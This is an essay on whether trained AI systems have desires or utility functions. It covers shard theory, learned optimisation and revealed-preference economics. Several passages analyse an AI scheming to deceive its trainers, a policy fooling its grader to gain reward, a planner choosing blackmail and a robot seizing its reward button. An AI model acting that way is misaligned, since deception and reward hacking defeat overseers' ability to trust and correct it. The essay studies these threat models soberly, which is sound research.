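# Do trained AI systems have desires? Eliminativism about goals and utility functions in learned agents

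## What it would mean for a trained network to want something

Eliminativism about desire, applied to artificial intelligence, is the view that nothing inside a trained AI system is a desire, so explanations of its behaviour should not use the word. Its main opponent is realism about goals, the view that some trained systems contain inner states that are their goals and that cause their behaviour. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether everyday talk of beliefs and desires refers to anything real even in people. The debate about AI matters for safety because many warnings about advanced systems start with a system that wants something its makers did not intend.

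*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot rolls forward, sweeps the camera round and averages the colour values of the pixels. Wherever the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires at that spot and rolls on. Alexander points out that anyone watching would call it a blue-minimiser, a machine that wants less blue in the world. Yet no line of the program contains that goal. The program does not represent how much blue exists, predict what the laser will do, or rank one outcome above another.

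The goal description stops predicting the robot's behaviour in new circumstances. Alexander puts the robot in a room where a grey projector throws a blue hologram. Every time it enters, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, without effect. A machine that wanted to reduce blue would destroy the projector. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence and teaching it how holograms work makes no difference, because nothing connects that knowledge to the firing rule. If the robot is fitted with a lens that inverts colours, yellow things register as blue, and it shoots them without resisting the lens or correcting for it. One could patch the description ("it minimises whatever registers as blue in its current visual system, holograms excepted"), but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. Each patch accounts for the last surprise but doesn't help predict the next.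 He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer"; the goal of reducing blue belonged to whoever built it.

Wei Dai, replying beneath the essay, imagined a second robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn some other colour, and assigns negative value to blue cells. By stipulation it behaves just as Alexander's robot does, but unlike that robot it predicts outcomes and ranks them. We can't distinguish the two by their behaviour in the rooms tried so far, but we could by reading their code or by testing them under other conditions. For example, if we gave each a better model of the world, in which projectors cause blue patches, the second robot should turn its laser on the projector, while Alexander's would carry on as before. The same question arises for a trained network, but we have no readable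 code to check.

### Policy, reward, belief, desire

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. In training by gradient descent, a program runs the network on one example after another, each time measuring the error in the output and changing every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with Tolstoy's line about unhappy families. When the text so far ends in "unhappy in its own", training raises the probability a language model gives to "way". In a further phase, people or other AI systems rate whole responses, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely.

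Training produces a policy, the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. The blue robot's policy can be stated in a sentence or two, while a language model's is spread over billions of weights. Some training processes use a number called reward to strengthen or weaken behaviour, and this number acts on the policy from outside. A system can receive high reward throughout training without containing anything that refers to reward, just as the robot's code need not mention the terrorists in blue uniforms whom Alexander imagines its builders were hunting.

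Belief and desire differ in their direction of fit with the world, as a thermostat crudely illustrates. A belief is like the thermometer reading, which is wrong and ought to change if it disagrees with the room. A desire is like the dial setting, because when the setting and the room disagree, the heater changes the room. A desire, then, is a state that together with beliefs moves an agent to bring something about, and what the agent desires is its goal. Everyday psychology connects the two with a rule of thumb, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* states roughly as follows: someone who desires X, and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, will tend to do Y unless something interferes.

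A utility function is a mathematical relative of desire. It assigns a number U(o) to each outcome o, in such a way that the agent's choices go to the higher number. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a. It represents the agent's beliefs, and U represents its desires. Suppose U is 1 if the blue patch disappears and 0 if it remains. If shooting the projector has a 90% chance of removing the patch and shooting the hologram has no chance, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility shoots the projector. This calculation doesn't settle whether a utility function must exist somewhere inside the agent or may simply summarise its choices. Economists who work with "revealed preference" use the function only as a summary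 of choices.

### Three positions

Realists about goals look for states with causal powers. Their conditions often come from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out a version for desires in AI systems. The state must have causal powers and a content that can be assessed against the world, and the everyday generalisations about desire must be largely true of it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a less committal approach from David Lewis, which collects the platitudes of everyday psychology and then looks for whatever states make them true. Some discussions of AI also assume a "goal slot", a separate part of the network whose contents one could rewrite while the planning machinery stayed the same, but this is an extra claim about architecture that realism does not require.

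Eliminativists expect the search for desires in trained networks to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes elimination from mere revision. When physicists came to understand electromagnetic radiation, they identified light with a form of it and continued to believe in light. Doctors stopped believing in demons once they understood the disorders demons had been blamed for, because nothing in the new explanations resembled a demon. Eliminativists think the same will happen to desire in networks. A milder possibility is that "what the model wants" is like the category of weeds, which exist but are of no use to botanists as a category because it lumps together unrelated plants. "What the model wants" might likewise lump together planning, imitation and habit. The encyclopedia doesn't call this eliminativism, reasonably, because the members of the category are real.

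Interpretationists can judge whether a network has desires without looking inside it. In Goldstein and Lederman's formulation, quoted by Smolin and Wilder (2026) in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the more cautious terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

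Matt MacDermott and colleagues use a similar idea to measure goal-directedness. They count a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its decisions can be predicted by assuming it is optimising that function. A mouse that always takes the uniquely best route to the cheese gets the highest score, and one that wanders at random gets the lowest. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that every route is equally good in a maze without cheese, so the measure cannot distinguish looking for cheese from wandering about. A score of zero there does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. It is also unclear whether the goal being measured is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that such scores measure how well a model fits a system and cannot be considered objective.

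An interpretationist can accept much of that, since interpretationism is about how well an attributed desire fits behavior. The harder problem is deciding what range of situations the fit has to cover. In a world of ordinary blue objects, "it wants less blue" predicts the behavior of Alexander's robot very well, but it no longer does once holograms are added. A realist will say that this is why the system's internals matter, because they affect what it would do in situations nobody has tried.

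"Reductionism" about goals has two nearly opposite meanings in this debate. Alexander calls people reductionists if they hope to find goals in the machinery, as neurons or lines of code, which makes them realists about goals, and he contrasts them with eliminativists. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use "goal reductionism" for the view that an AI has no true underlying goal. On this view, it learns a collection of heuristics that particular contexts activate, and people may or may not find it useful to summarise the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. This is close to eliminativism, but Belrose and Pope also allow that one can "usefully" describe a trained system as pursuing a goal, which an interpretationist would say too. Their list of philosophical allies includes both Daniel Dennett, the best-known source of interpretationism,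 and the eliminativists Paul and Patricia Churchland.

### Four things one could give up

"Does it have desires?" runs together at least four claims about what is inside a system, and the evidence for each is different.

In the most specific sense, a network wants something if it contains an explicit utility function, a component that scores predicted outcomes and whose scores determine the choice. Consistent choices are weak evidence for this, because they show only that a function could summarise the behaviour. It would be better evidence to find the component, alter its scores and see the choices change to match. Even then, the scores might be a poor guide to what the whole system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for a number of operation plans, has a classifier estimate the risk of a malpractice suit from each, and picks the plan with the lowest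 estimate. This planner has an explicit scoring function. They argue that if it searched through vastly more plans, it would find ones that happen to fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate, rather than start scheming to prevent lawsuits. A realist could answer that the planner does have a goal, a low classifier score, but draws on a narrow supply of plans. Either way, finding an objective inside a system is not enough to predict how the system will behave.

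A system can have a single unified goal without having a utility function. A robot that cleared each room of blue objects by whatever means worked, and then stopped, would have such a goal. The evidence for one is that the system pursues the same outcome in situations that have little in common, and finds new means when the old ones fail. Failure on such a test is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the system's beliefs as well as its desires. Wei Dai's planner, for example, also shoots at the hologram, but it does so because its model of the world is wrong.

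A still weaker claim is that a system has several local goal representations, inner states that each track some target and affect behaviour directed at it, perhaps only in certain contexts. Shard theory, an account of what training produces, describes learned agents in much this way. To test for such a state, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts the target from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the target. To show that the network uses this information, researchers have to change the activations to encode a different target and check whether the network's behaviour shifts towards it.

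Rajcic and Søgaard are doubtful about probing for goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment is weak support for that conclusion, because the networks only sorted points into classes and did not pursue goals, and a failure to read raw weights is little evidence about what could be read from activations. Their other objection is stronger. Two systems could be directed at the same target through different inner workings, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other.

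The last claim is that the system has any desire-like state at all. One well-confirmed local goal representation would nearly establish this, but no single failed search could refute it. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that networks which spread their information across all their connections have no separate structures to serve as individual beliefs, and that if such models of memory proved right, this would count against everyday psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that a finer analysis can identify the parts that play the causal roles. The same reply applies to desires, because a failure to find them always depends on the tools used. It also depends on how desire is defined. Friedman and Duede cite a list of eight marks of desire, of which a system needs only "enough". The list includes a disposition to act and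 a disposition to take pleasure, the second of which is far harder to check in a network.

Partial eliminativists reject some of these claims and accept others. They might deny that a network has a utility function but accept that it has a single goal, or deny both and accept that it has several local goals. The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones, since the hospital planner has an explicit scoring function but, if Belrose and Pope are right, no overall goal that matches it.

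One can also hold that a trained network has beliefs but no desires, and for language models the current evidence leans toward this view. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that these models have inner representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that desires would require. Friedman and Duede note that researchers have made few attempts to identify desires inside language models but have done plenty of work on beliefs, so part of the gap in evidence may reflect where they have looked.

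Smolin and Wilder offer a behavioural case that language models have beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments). For each case they used 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred a single number per case, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict answers that had not been used to infer it. For highly capable models, it ranked these answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

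The experiment provides almost no evidence about desire, because 12 of the 13 decision prompts specified the payoffs. One offered a bet that won two points or lost one, for instance, which a player who maximises expected points should take whenever the chance of winning exceeds a third. The strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted switched its choice close to the threshold implied by the payoffs. The model was therefore applying its own beliefs to payoffs the user had given it.

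The conditions for belief that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed for language models suggest that a system can have beliefs without desires, even though the everyday rule of thumb links beliefs to action only through desires. They require representations that are accurate where one would expect accuracy, cohere with one another, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the system does. None of the four conditions mentions a desire. Something must still carry the system from belief to output, and in Smolin and Wilder's set-up it was an instruction plus whatever training had done to make the model follow it. A realist may want to call that effect of training a desire to follow instructions and an eliminativist will call it a habit, but the betting data fit both descriptions.

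## The argument over what training builds: one goal or many triggered heuristics

One way to decide whether a model has a desire to follow instructions or only a habit is to ask which its training was more likely to produce. According to shard theory, training produces many separate influences on decisions, each active mainly in situations like those in which it was learned. An older account, learned optimisation, describes a network that searches possible plans for the one that best serves an internal objective.

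### How a reflex could grow into a desire

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain where people's values come from, in a way that would also apply to AI. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as influences on decision-making that are formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts.

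Pope and Turner's running example is a small child and a pouch of juice. At first the child moves more or less at random. One movement happens to bring the pouch to her mouth, she tastes sugar, and a simple inborn circuit releases reward. Her brain then strengthens the computations that led to the reward, a step called credit assignment. At this stage, those computations form a crude rule, roughly "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it". The rule fires whenever the scene looks similar, and each success makes it stronger.

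Her brain is also learning to predict what she will see and hear next, and so builds a model of the world. Once that model can represent a pouch that is out of sight, she can also get juice by turning round or walking to the kitchen, and reward strengthens the computations behind those actions. Her behaviour then depends on where she believes the juice is, as well as on what she can see. Pope and Turner call the result a juice shard.

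She will acquire other shards in the same way. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. If the juice is in the kitchen and the friend is in the garden, she can't act on both shards at once. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans. This is a metaphor: each shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely. One simple way to write it down, to which shard theory is not committed, gives each plan p in context c a score:

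S(p, c) = Σ aᵢ(c) × bᵢ(p)

Here bᵢ(p) is how strongly shard i favours the plan, and aᵢ(c) is how active the shard is in that context. Suppose the friend shard always has an activation of 2, while the juice shard has 3 in the kitchen and 1 elsewhere. Each shard gives its own plan a score of 1 and the other plan 0. In the kitchen the child drinks juice (3 against 2), and in the garden she goes on playing (2 against 1). If the activations were the same everywhere, the total score would be an ordinary utility function. Because they vary with context, no fixed ranking of juice and play fits her choices.

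The case for expecting the same in AI rests partly on an analogy with the brain. In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope said that the genome sets up the cortex's initial structure but stores little behaviour in it, and that the brain learns mostly by predicting its own sensory input, with a little reinforcement on top. Developers train language models similarly, first to predict text and then with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement. The two processes may not match closely, but the juice story depends on only one part of the analogy, that reinforcement strengthens whatever computations were active at the time.

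Pope also told Filan that people have values in two senses. They prefer some plans to others, and they have a bias in which plans occur to them. Someone working out how to get someone's mother out of a burning building will imagine firefighters carrying her out, and probably won't imagine an explosion that throws her clear. Filan objected that plans also come to mind because they are easy or familiar, which doesn't seem to have much to do with values. Pope answered that we call a tendency a value partly because other people encourage it and partly because we endorse it on reflection. That is a reasonable account of how people use the word, but we can't use it to tell a network's values from its habits by looking at its proposals.

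### What reward does to a network

Turner made a related argument about reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It is easiest to see in REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. After a system takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the algorithm changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. α is a small step size. Reward only scales the step. A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves them the other way. The network never receives R as an input unless its designers arrange for that.

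Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Most of what the robot computes while doing this concerns rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button changes its weights, Turner sees no reason for it to try to seize the button, because no thought about the button has ever led to reward. He says that people who expect the robot to think "if this leads to reward, do it" should explain why they don't expect a robot trained in a blue room to think "if this leads to the wall being blue, do it".

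Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward, so it need not produce agents that seek reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a place marked by the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking that place and seeking red things. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it did not produce people who care about that above everything else. Some theorems show that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but they assume that rewards anywhere in the world eventually influence what the agent does. Turner points out that under those conditions, the algorithm could force you to cross the world for cocaine you had never tried.

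I think these points defeat the simple inference from "trained on reward" to "wants reward".

They leave open whether a system could come to seek reward by some other route. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which include REINFORCE. He also named two cases that might turn out differently. One is training on many unrelated tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, where reward may be the only thing the tasks share. The other is a language model that has already learned from a lot of text before reinforcement learning begins.

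Developers now train their main models in both of these ways. A pretrained model has processed many descriptions of people working out what an examiner wants, and very few of people trying to turn walls blue, so Turner's question about the blue room has a plausible answer for such a model. Aiming at the grader can also earn more reward than aiming at the task. Suppose doing the task earns the reward in 95 of 100 episodes, and only fooling the grader earns it in the other five. A policy that aims at the grader's approval can collect all 100 rewards, five more than a policy that aims at the task.

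This suggests that training may leave a mixture of motives. In a crude model, each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by e^(0.1 × r), where r is the average reward it earns. Two motives that earn the same reward keep their starting proportions, however long training lasts. But if a reward-seeking motive starts with 1% of the influence and earns an average of 1.00 per round while its only rival earns 0.95, the two have equal influence after about 920 rounds. The mixture therefore depends on what pretraining supplied, how long reinforcement went on, and how often the grader could be fooled. The model leaves out interactions between motives. Real motives would share weights inside a network, so strengthening one might strengthen or weaken another.

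Philosophers have found the same ambiguity in people. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx asks what in humans, if anything, corresponds to the reward function in reinforcement learning, and finds two opposing requirements for an answer. Reward should be simple enough to match inborn signals that drive learning, but also something an agent tries to achieve. Turner's rubbish robot shows how a signal could meet the first requirement but not the second.

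### A network that searches

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known statement of the rival picture in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything, though its designer did. A trained network could be like the bottle cap, or it could run its own search, in which case they call it a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

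Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's mesa-objective from its "behavioural objective", the one its behaviour appears to serve. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective, which assigns 1 to doing what the cap does and 0 to anything else. Their definition of a mesa-objective is therefore a realist one that behaviour alone, however orderly, cannot satisfy.

They argue that varied tasks favour search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, but no list of rules covers every position in chess. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimisation in total. Building a network that does x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits. Training spreads the remainder over all N situations, while the network can apply its own search in full to whichever one it meets. The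 best x is the one that maximises

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and the network's own search supplies about 5% of the optimisation in each. With 50 kinds, the best x is 25, and the share rises to about 77%.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its result depends largely on the assumption that situations have nothing in common. But a language model's tasks overlap heavily. Knowing how to check a sum helps with accounts, physics and recipes, so training doesn't have to divide its effort so many ways. Hubinger and colleagues also describe pressures against search. Developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, which favours heuristics worked out in advance. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, and a half-built search procedure may be useless. Some of this has changed since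 2019, because language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more time and memory for something like search.

Even if a network searches, it may not have a coherent goal. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search gives enough structure for coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Shard theory is compatible with search, since a child with a juice shard may well plan a route to the kitchen. It differs from the one-goal view on whether a single objective ranks all the plans.

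### The case against goal realism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument for scheming. On this argument, because many different goals would lead an AI to deceive its trainers, training is likely to produce one of them. As part of their case, Belrose and Pope attack the idea that an AI's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour.

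Belrose and Pope begin with the goal slot. A planner that could pursue any goal placed in the slot would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal and pass up shortcuts that work only for that goal. They take this point from Beren Millidge and add that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained modules.

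Engineers do better without ready-made modules, but a network may still develop its own, just as evolution shaped whole animals that ended up with separate hearts and livers. Defenders of learned search also argue that networks generalise because training favours compact functions over long lists of cases, and that a general search procedure is a compact substitute for thousands of routines. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in this one. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger argued for a corrected counting argument, and the commenters who sided with them made simplicity central to it. It remains uncertain whether search is the compact option for current networks, because nobody has defined search precisely enough to settle the matter. In any case,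 a network could pursue one goal very effectively with machinery that would be useless for any other, so the inefficiency of goal slots is a good reason to doubt that goals are easy to swap but a poor reason to doubt that networks have them.

Belrose and Pope next argue that an inner objective could be irrelevant even if it existed. Their example is a hospital planner that picks whichever of a language model's N plans a classifier rates least risky. They compare the classifier's score to evidence that updates the language model's prior over plans. This prior limits what the planner can pick. If the model proposes a certain kind of plan with probability p, the planner picks such a plan with probability at most N × p. If the model proposes blackmail once in a billion plans and N is 1,000, the chance of blackmail is at most one in a million, however the classifier scores the plans. When N is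 very large, the limit is too weak to matter, and they rely instead on the claim that a classifier trained on past lawsuits would not rate blackmail as low-risk.

The limit also fails if training changes the proposals. Suppose the hospital rewards the language model whenever one of its plans gets a low risk score. Plans that score well, including any odd ones, will then become more common, so p is no longer fixed. The objective also matters in the original planner, because reversing the sign of the classifier's output would give the hospital the riskiest plan on the list. Pope's own account of human values has the same two parts as the planner, a source of plans and a preference among them, and he counts both as values.

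A third argument concerns what a goal is about. Jerry Fodor observed that a frog that snaps at flies is also snapping at small black dots. Where nearly all black dots are flies, both descriptions fit equally well, and natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, think he was wrong to assume that the frog has an inner goal with a precise content. They say evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

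But a goal can be vague and still have large effects. If a very clever frog could breed flies by the billion, knowing whether it wanted flies or black dots wouldn't help its neighbours, because the flies would be both. The difference matters when something fits one description but not the other. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the door or to a red object. Before that test there may have been no fact about which it "really" wanted, but its weights already determine where it will go.

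A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained a system on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that the right behaviour can be fairly easy to train. It also shows that trainers have to anticipate which variations matter, and a system in use will meet situations that nobody anticipated.

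### Predicting the next move

The last argument is that AI behaviour is easier to predict without positing inner goals. Belrose and Pope hold that gradient descent shapes nearly all AIs to imitate some distribution of data. They treat reinforcement learning as a generalised form of imitation, in which the system copies its better attempts and is pushed away from its worse ones. If the data show people pursuing a goal, a system that models the data well will behave as though it pursues a similar one. They concede that data may contain conflicting patterns, and that it's an open question which ones a system will follow in unfamiliar situations.

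Those are the situations in which talk of goals is useful. A chess program might never have promoted a pawn to a knight in any game you have watched. Players almost always choose a queen, but in rare positions a knight wins and a queen doesn't. You would expect the program to choose a knight in such a position if you thought of it as trying to win, but not if you thought of it as a list of habits. A defender of heuristics could say that the program has a habit of preferring moves that lead to checkmate. That would give the right prediction, but a habit that general is hard to tell apart from a goal.

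The goal description still has limits. The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* started an argument over how far such examples generalise. A chess program can output only legal moves, so "trying to win" predicts a knight promotion but not an attempt to bribe the opponent. The post's author suspected that many people worried about AI believe that enough optimisation would make even a chess program dangerous. Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, replied that they had never heard anyone express that belief. The author also said that the post could have been about language models, except that their supposed goal is much less clear. This is a difficulty for realists. A language model can act in far more ways than a chess program, so a goal would affect its behaviour more, but it is also harder to say what the goal is.

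Many critics of Belrose and Pope accept that goal slots are unlikely but still expect robust goals. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Matthew Barnett wrote that people will deliberately build AIs with goals in the ordinary sense, and that the designers will not have intended some of those goals. Belrose replied that she and Pope had not meant to deny that goals will describe some AIs well. She said their case against goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accepted some version of the reasoning behind the counting argument. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they were criticising, gave the example of a person who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and whose representation of that goal is part of the explanation for the purchase.

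After these exchanges, the two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Belrose accepts goals as descriptions, and Barnett doesn't need them to be a separate part of the system. They could still disagree about how far a description that fits the training data will apply outside it.

### Do shards merge?

A system might start out as a bundle of shards and end up with a single goal. For example, a robot might learn to put rubbish in kitchen bins, wipe tables and pick clothes up off the floor, and then move with its owner to a boat, where many of the triggers for these habits are missing. If it can reflect on its habits, it might conclude that they all served to keep a place tidy, and work out new ones for the boat. It might then treat tidiness as another habit, ask what that was for, and arrive at something like the comfort of the people on board. Some people who accept most of shard theory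 expect capable systems to repeat this step until one overall goal covers everything. They think training in varied surroundings would encourage this, because a system that can rebuild its habits copes better with change.

People do behave a little like this. Someone who has enjoyed meat for decades may give it up after hearing an argument. Deliberation seems able to override shards, not just add up their influence. There is also practical pressure towards consistency. If a child keeps leaving her game in the garden to get juice from the kitchen, but loses interest in the juice as soon as she is back outside, she spends the afternoon walking back and forth and gets little of either.

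Pope and Turner doubt that reflection ends in a single goal, because the existing shards direct it. Turner argues that a robot that cares about rubbish would foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it care about something else, and so would leave the button alone. The same foresight should make a shard resist any merger that leaves out what it favours. Pope told Filan that people have preferences about their preferences, and want to keep some more than others. A programmer might happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but would not want to stop being a good person. Such reflection strengthens some values and discards others, and there's no obvious reason it should leave exactly one.

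Some of the disagreement is about what would count as merging. If the child settles on a fixed rate of exchange between juice and play, her shards have merged into a utility function with two terms. That function needn't favor unlimited juice, since the juice shard might stop activating after two pouches. Believers in merging can accept a goal with many terms, and shard theorists can accept some bargaining between shards, but they disagree about whether the weight on each term would stop depending on context. Both sides argue from introspection and imagined training runs, neither of which is a strong guide to what a real network would do.

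### Fewer desires, or more?

Shard theory can sound like eliminativism because it replaces a system's goal with a collection of "contextually activated" computations. Whether it removes desires depends on the stage of the juice story. The early rule "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it" is no more a desire than the firing rule in Alexander's blue-minimising robot. The mature shard counts as a desire for juice because it works with the child's beliefs about where the juice is and finds a new route when the old one is blocked.

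So shard theory posits many desires, at least in systems whose shards have matured. It is a partial eliminativism that gives up the single utility function but keeps local goals. Pope told Filan that he doubted there are goals that one could set arbitrarily, and that insofar as goals exist, they are more or less exclusively products of learning in neural systems. This claim concerns where goals come from and allows them to be real. Belrose and Pope's phrase "contextually-activated heuristics" leaves more room for eliminativism, because it covers both the grabbing reflex and the mature shard.

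Critics have complained that shard theory is hardly a theory and merely renames the common assumption that networks are bundles of heuristics. They have a point, because the claim that a network learned something that depends on context is compatible with almost any result. The theory is more informative if it implies that a network contains distinct states, each steering behaviour towards its own target, and that changing one state would shift behaviour towards or away from its target while leaving the other states in place. That claim is testable, and Turner and others have tried to test it in a network trained to solve mazes.

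## Utility as an inner state or as a summary of choices, in economics and in AI

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it contains shards. Many economists think their theory of choice doesn't require looking inside people. When they describe a shopper as maximising a utility function, they mean only that the function summarises a pattern in her purchases. If a utility function only has to summarise choices, we could find out what a trained network prefers by watching it choose, without working out what happens inside it.

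### Revealed preference

In the 1930s many economists believed that nobody could measure utility, which made it a poor foundation for a science. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to remove "the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics and rely on observable choices. His main condition was roughly that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another never buys the second when she could have afforded the first.

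Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2 on Monday, and a shopper buys one apple and four loaves for £9. She could have bought four apples and one loaf for £6. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and one loaf for £9, when she could have bought Monday's basket for £6. No utility function that rates more food above less can fit both choices, because Monday's implies that the basket with four loaves has the higher utility and Tuesday's implies that it has the lower. If her choices never conflict like this, even through a longer chain of purchases, some utility function fits them all.

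Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how the programme changed direction. Samuelson had hoped to get rid of utility, but his successors developed better tools for constructing it. Houthakker proved in 1950 that suitable conditions on choice have the same implications for demand as the older theory of preference. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict other choices.

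Beck separates this method from two claims that often accompany it. The first is that economists should accept only choices as evidence. The second, behaviourism about utility, is that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Mentalists hold instead that utilities and preferences are real states of mind. They can use the same method, but they regard the fitted function as a measurement of something in the person.

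### A utility number from one indifference

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a related result for risky choices in 1944. A lottery, in their sense, is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. In its usual modern form, their theorem starts from four axioms about an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
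- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to the same lottery with B in A's place.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of U.

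One indifference is enough to give a number to a middle outcome. Take someone who prefers a concert ticket to a book, and a book to nothing. The ends of the scale are arbitrary, so let U(concert) be 1 and U(nothing) be 0. Now offer her either the book or a lottery that gives the ticket with probability p and nothing otherwise, and vary p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.7, then

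U(book) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Independence then lets us use this number to predict her choices between other lotteries. An 80% chance of the book is as good to her as an 80% chance of playing the lottery she rated equal to the book, which comes to a 56% chance of the concert. So she should prefer an 80% chance of the book to a 50% chance of the concert, even though she has never been asked to compare them. If we had labeled the ends of the scale 20 and 120, the book would have come out at 90 and the predictions would have been the same.

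The theorem guarantees that a function represents her choices, but it implies nothing about how she makes them. It would apply equally to a program that calculated its answers and one that looked them up in a long table, provided the answers in the table obeyed the axioms. Two programs could also make the same choices using different calculations. Suppose both must choose between four points for certain and a coin toss that pays ten points on heads and nothing on tails. One program computes expected points, gets 4 and 5, and takes the toss. The other computes how far each option would fall short of the better one, on average. The certain four points fall short by six on heads, an average of 3, and the toss falls short by four on tails, an average of 2, so this program also takes the toss. The two programs will always agree, because for any given pair of options, the average shortfall is a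 fixed amount minus the expected points.

Anyone who thinks utilities are real therefore needs something besides choices to determine which calculation an agent is performing. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* considers expected utility alongside other rules for valuing options. A separate question is whether agents have any reason to obey the axioms, such as avoiding a series of trades that drains their money.

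### The case for leaving the mind out

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics" in 2008. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's paper. The first is that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory. The second is that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The third is that a theory should be a representation of choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. If the second claim is right, there is no difference worth discussing between the program that maximises expected points and the one that minimises the average shortfall.

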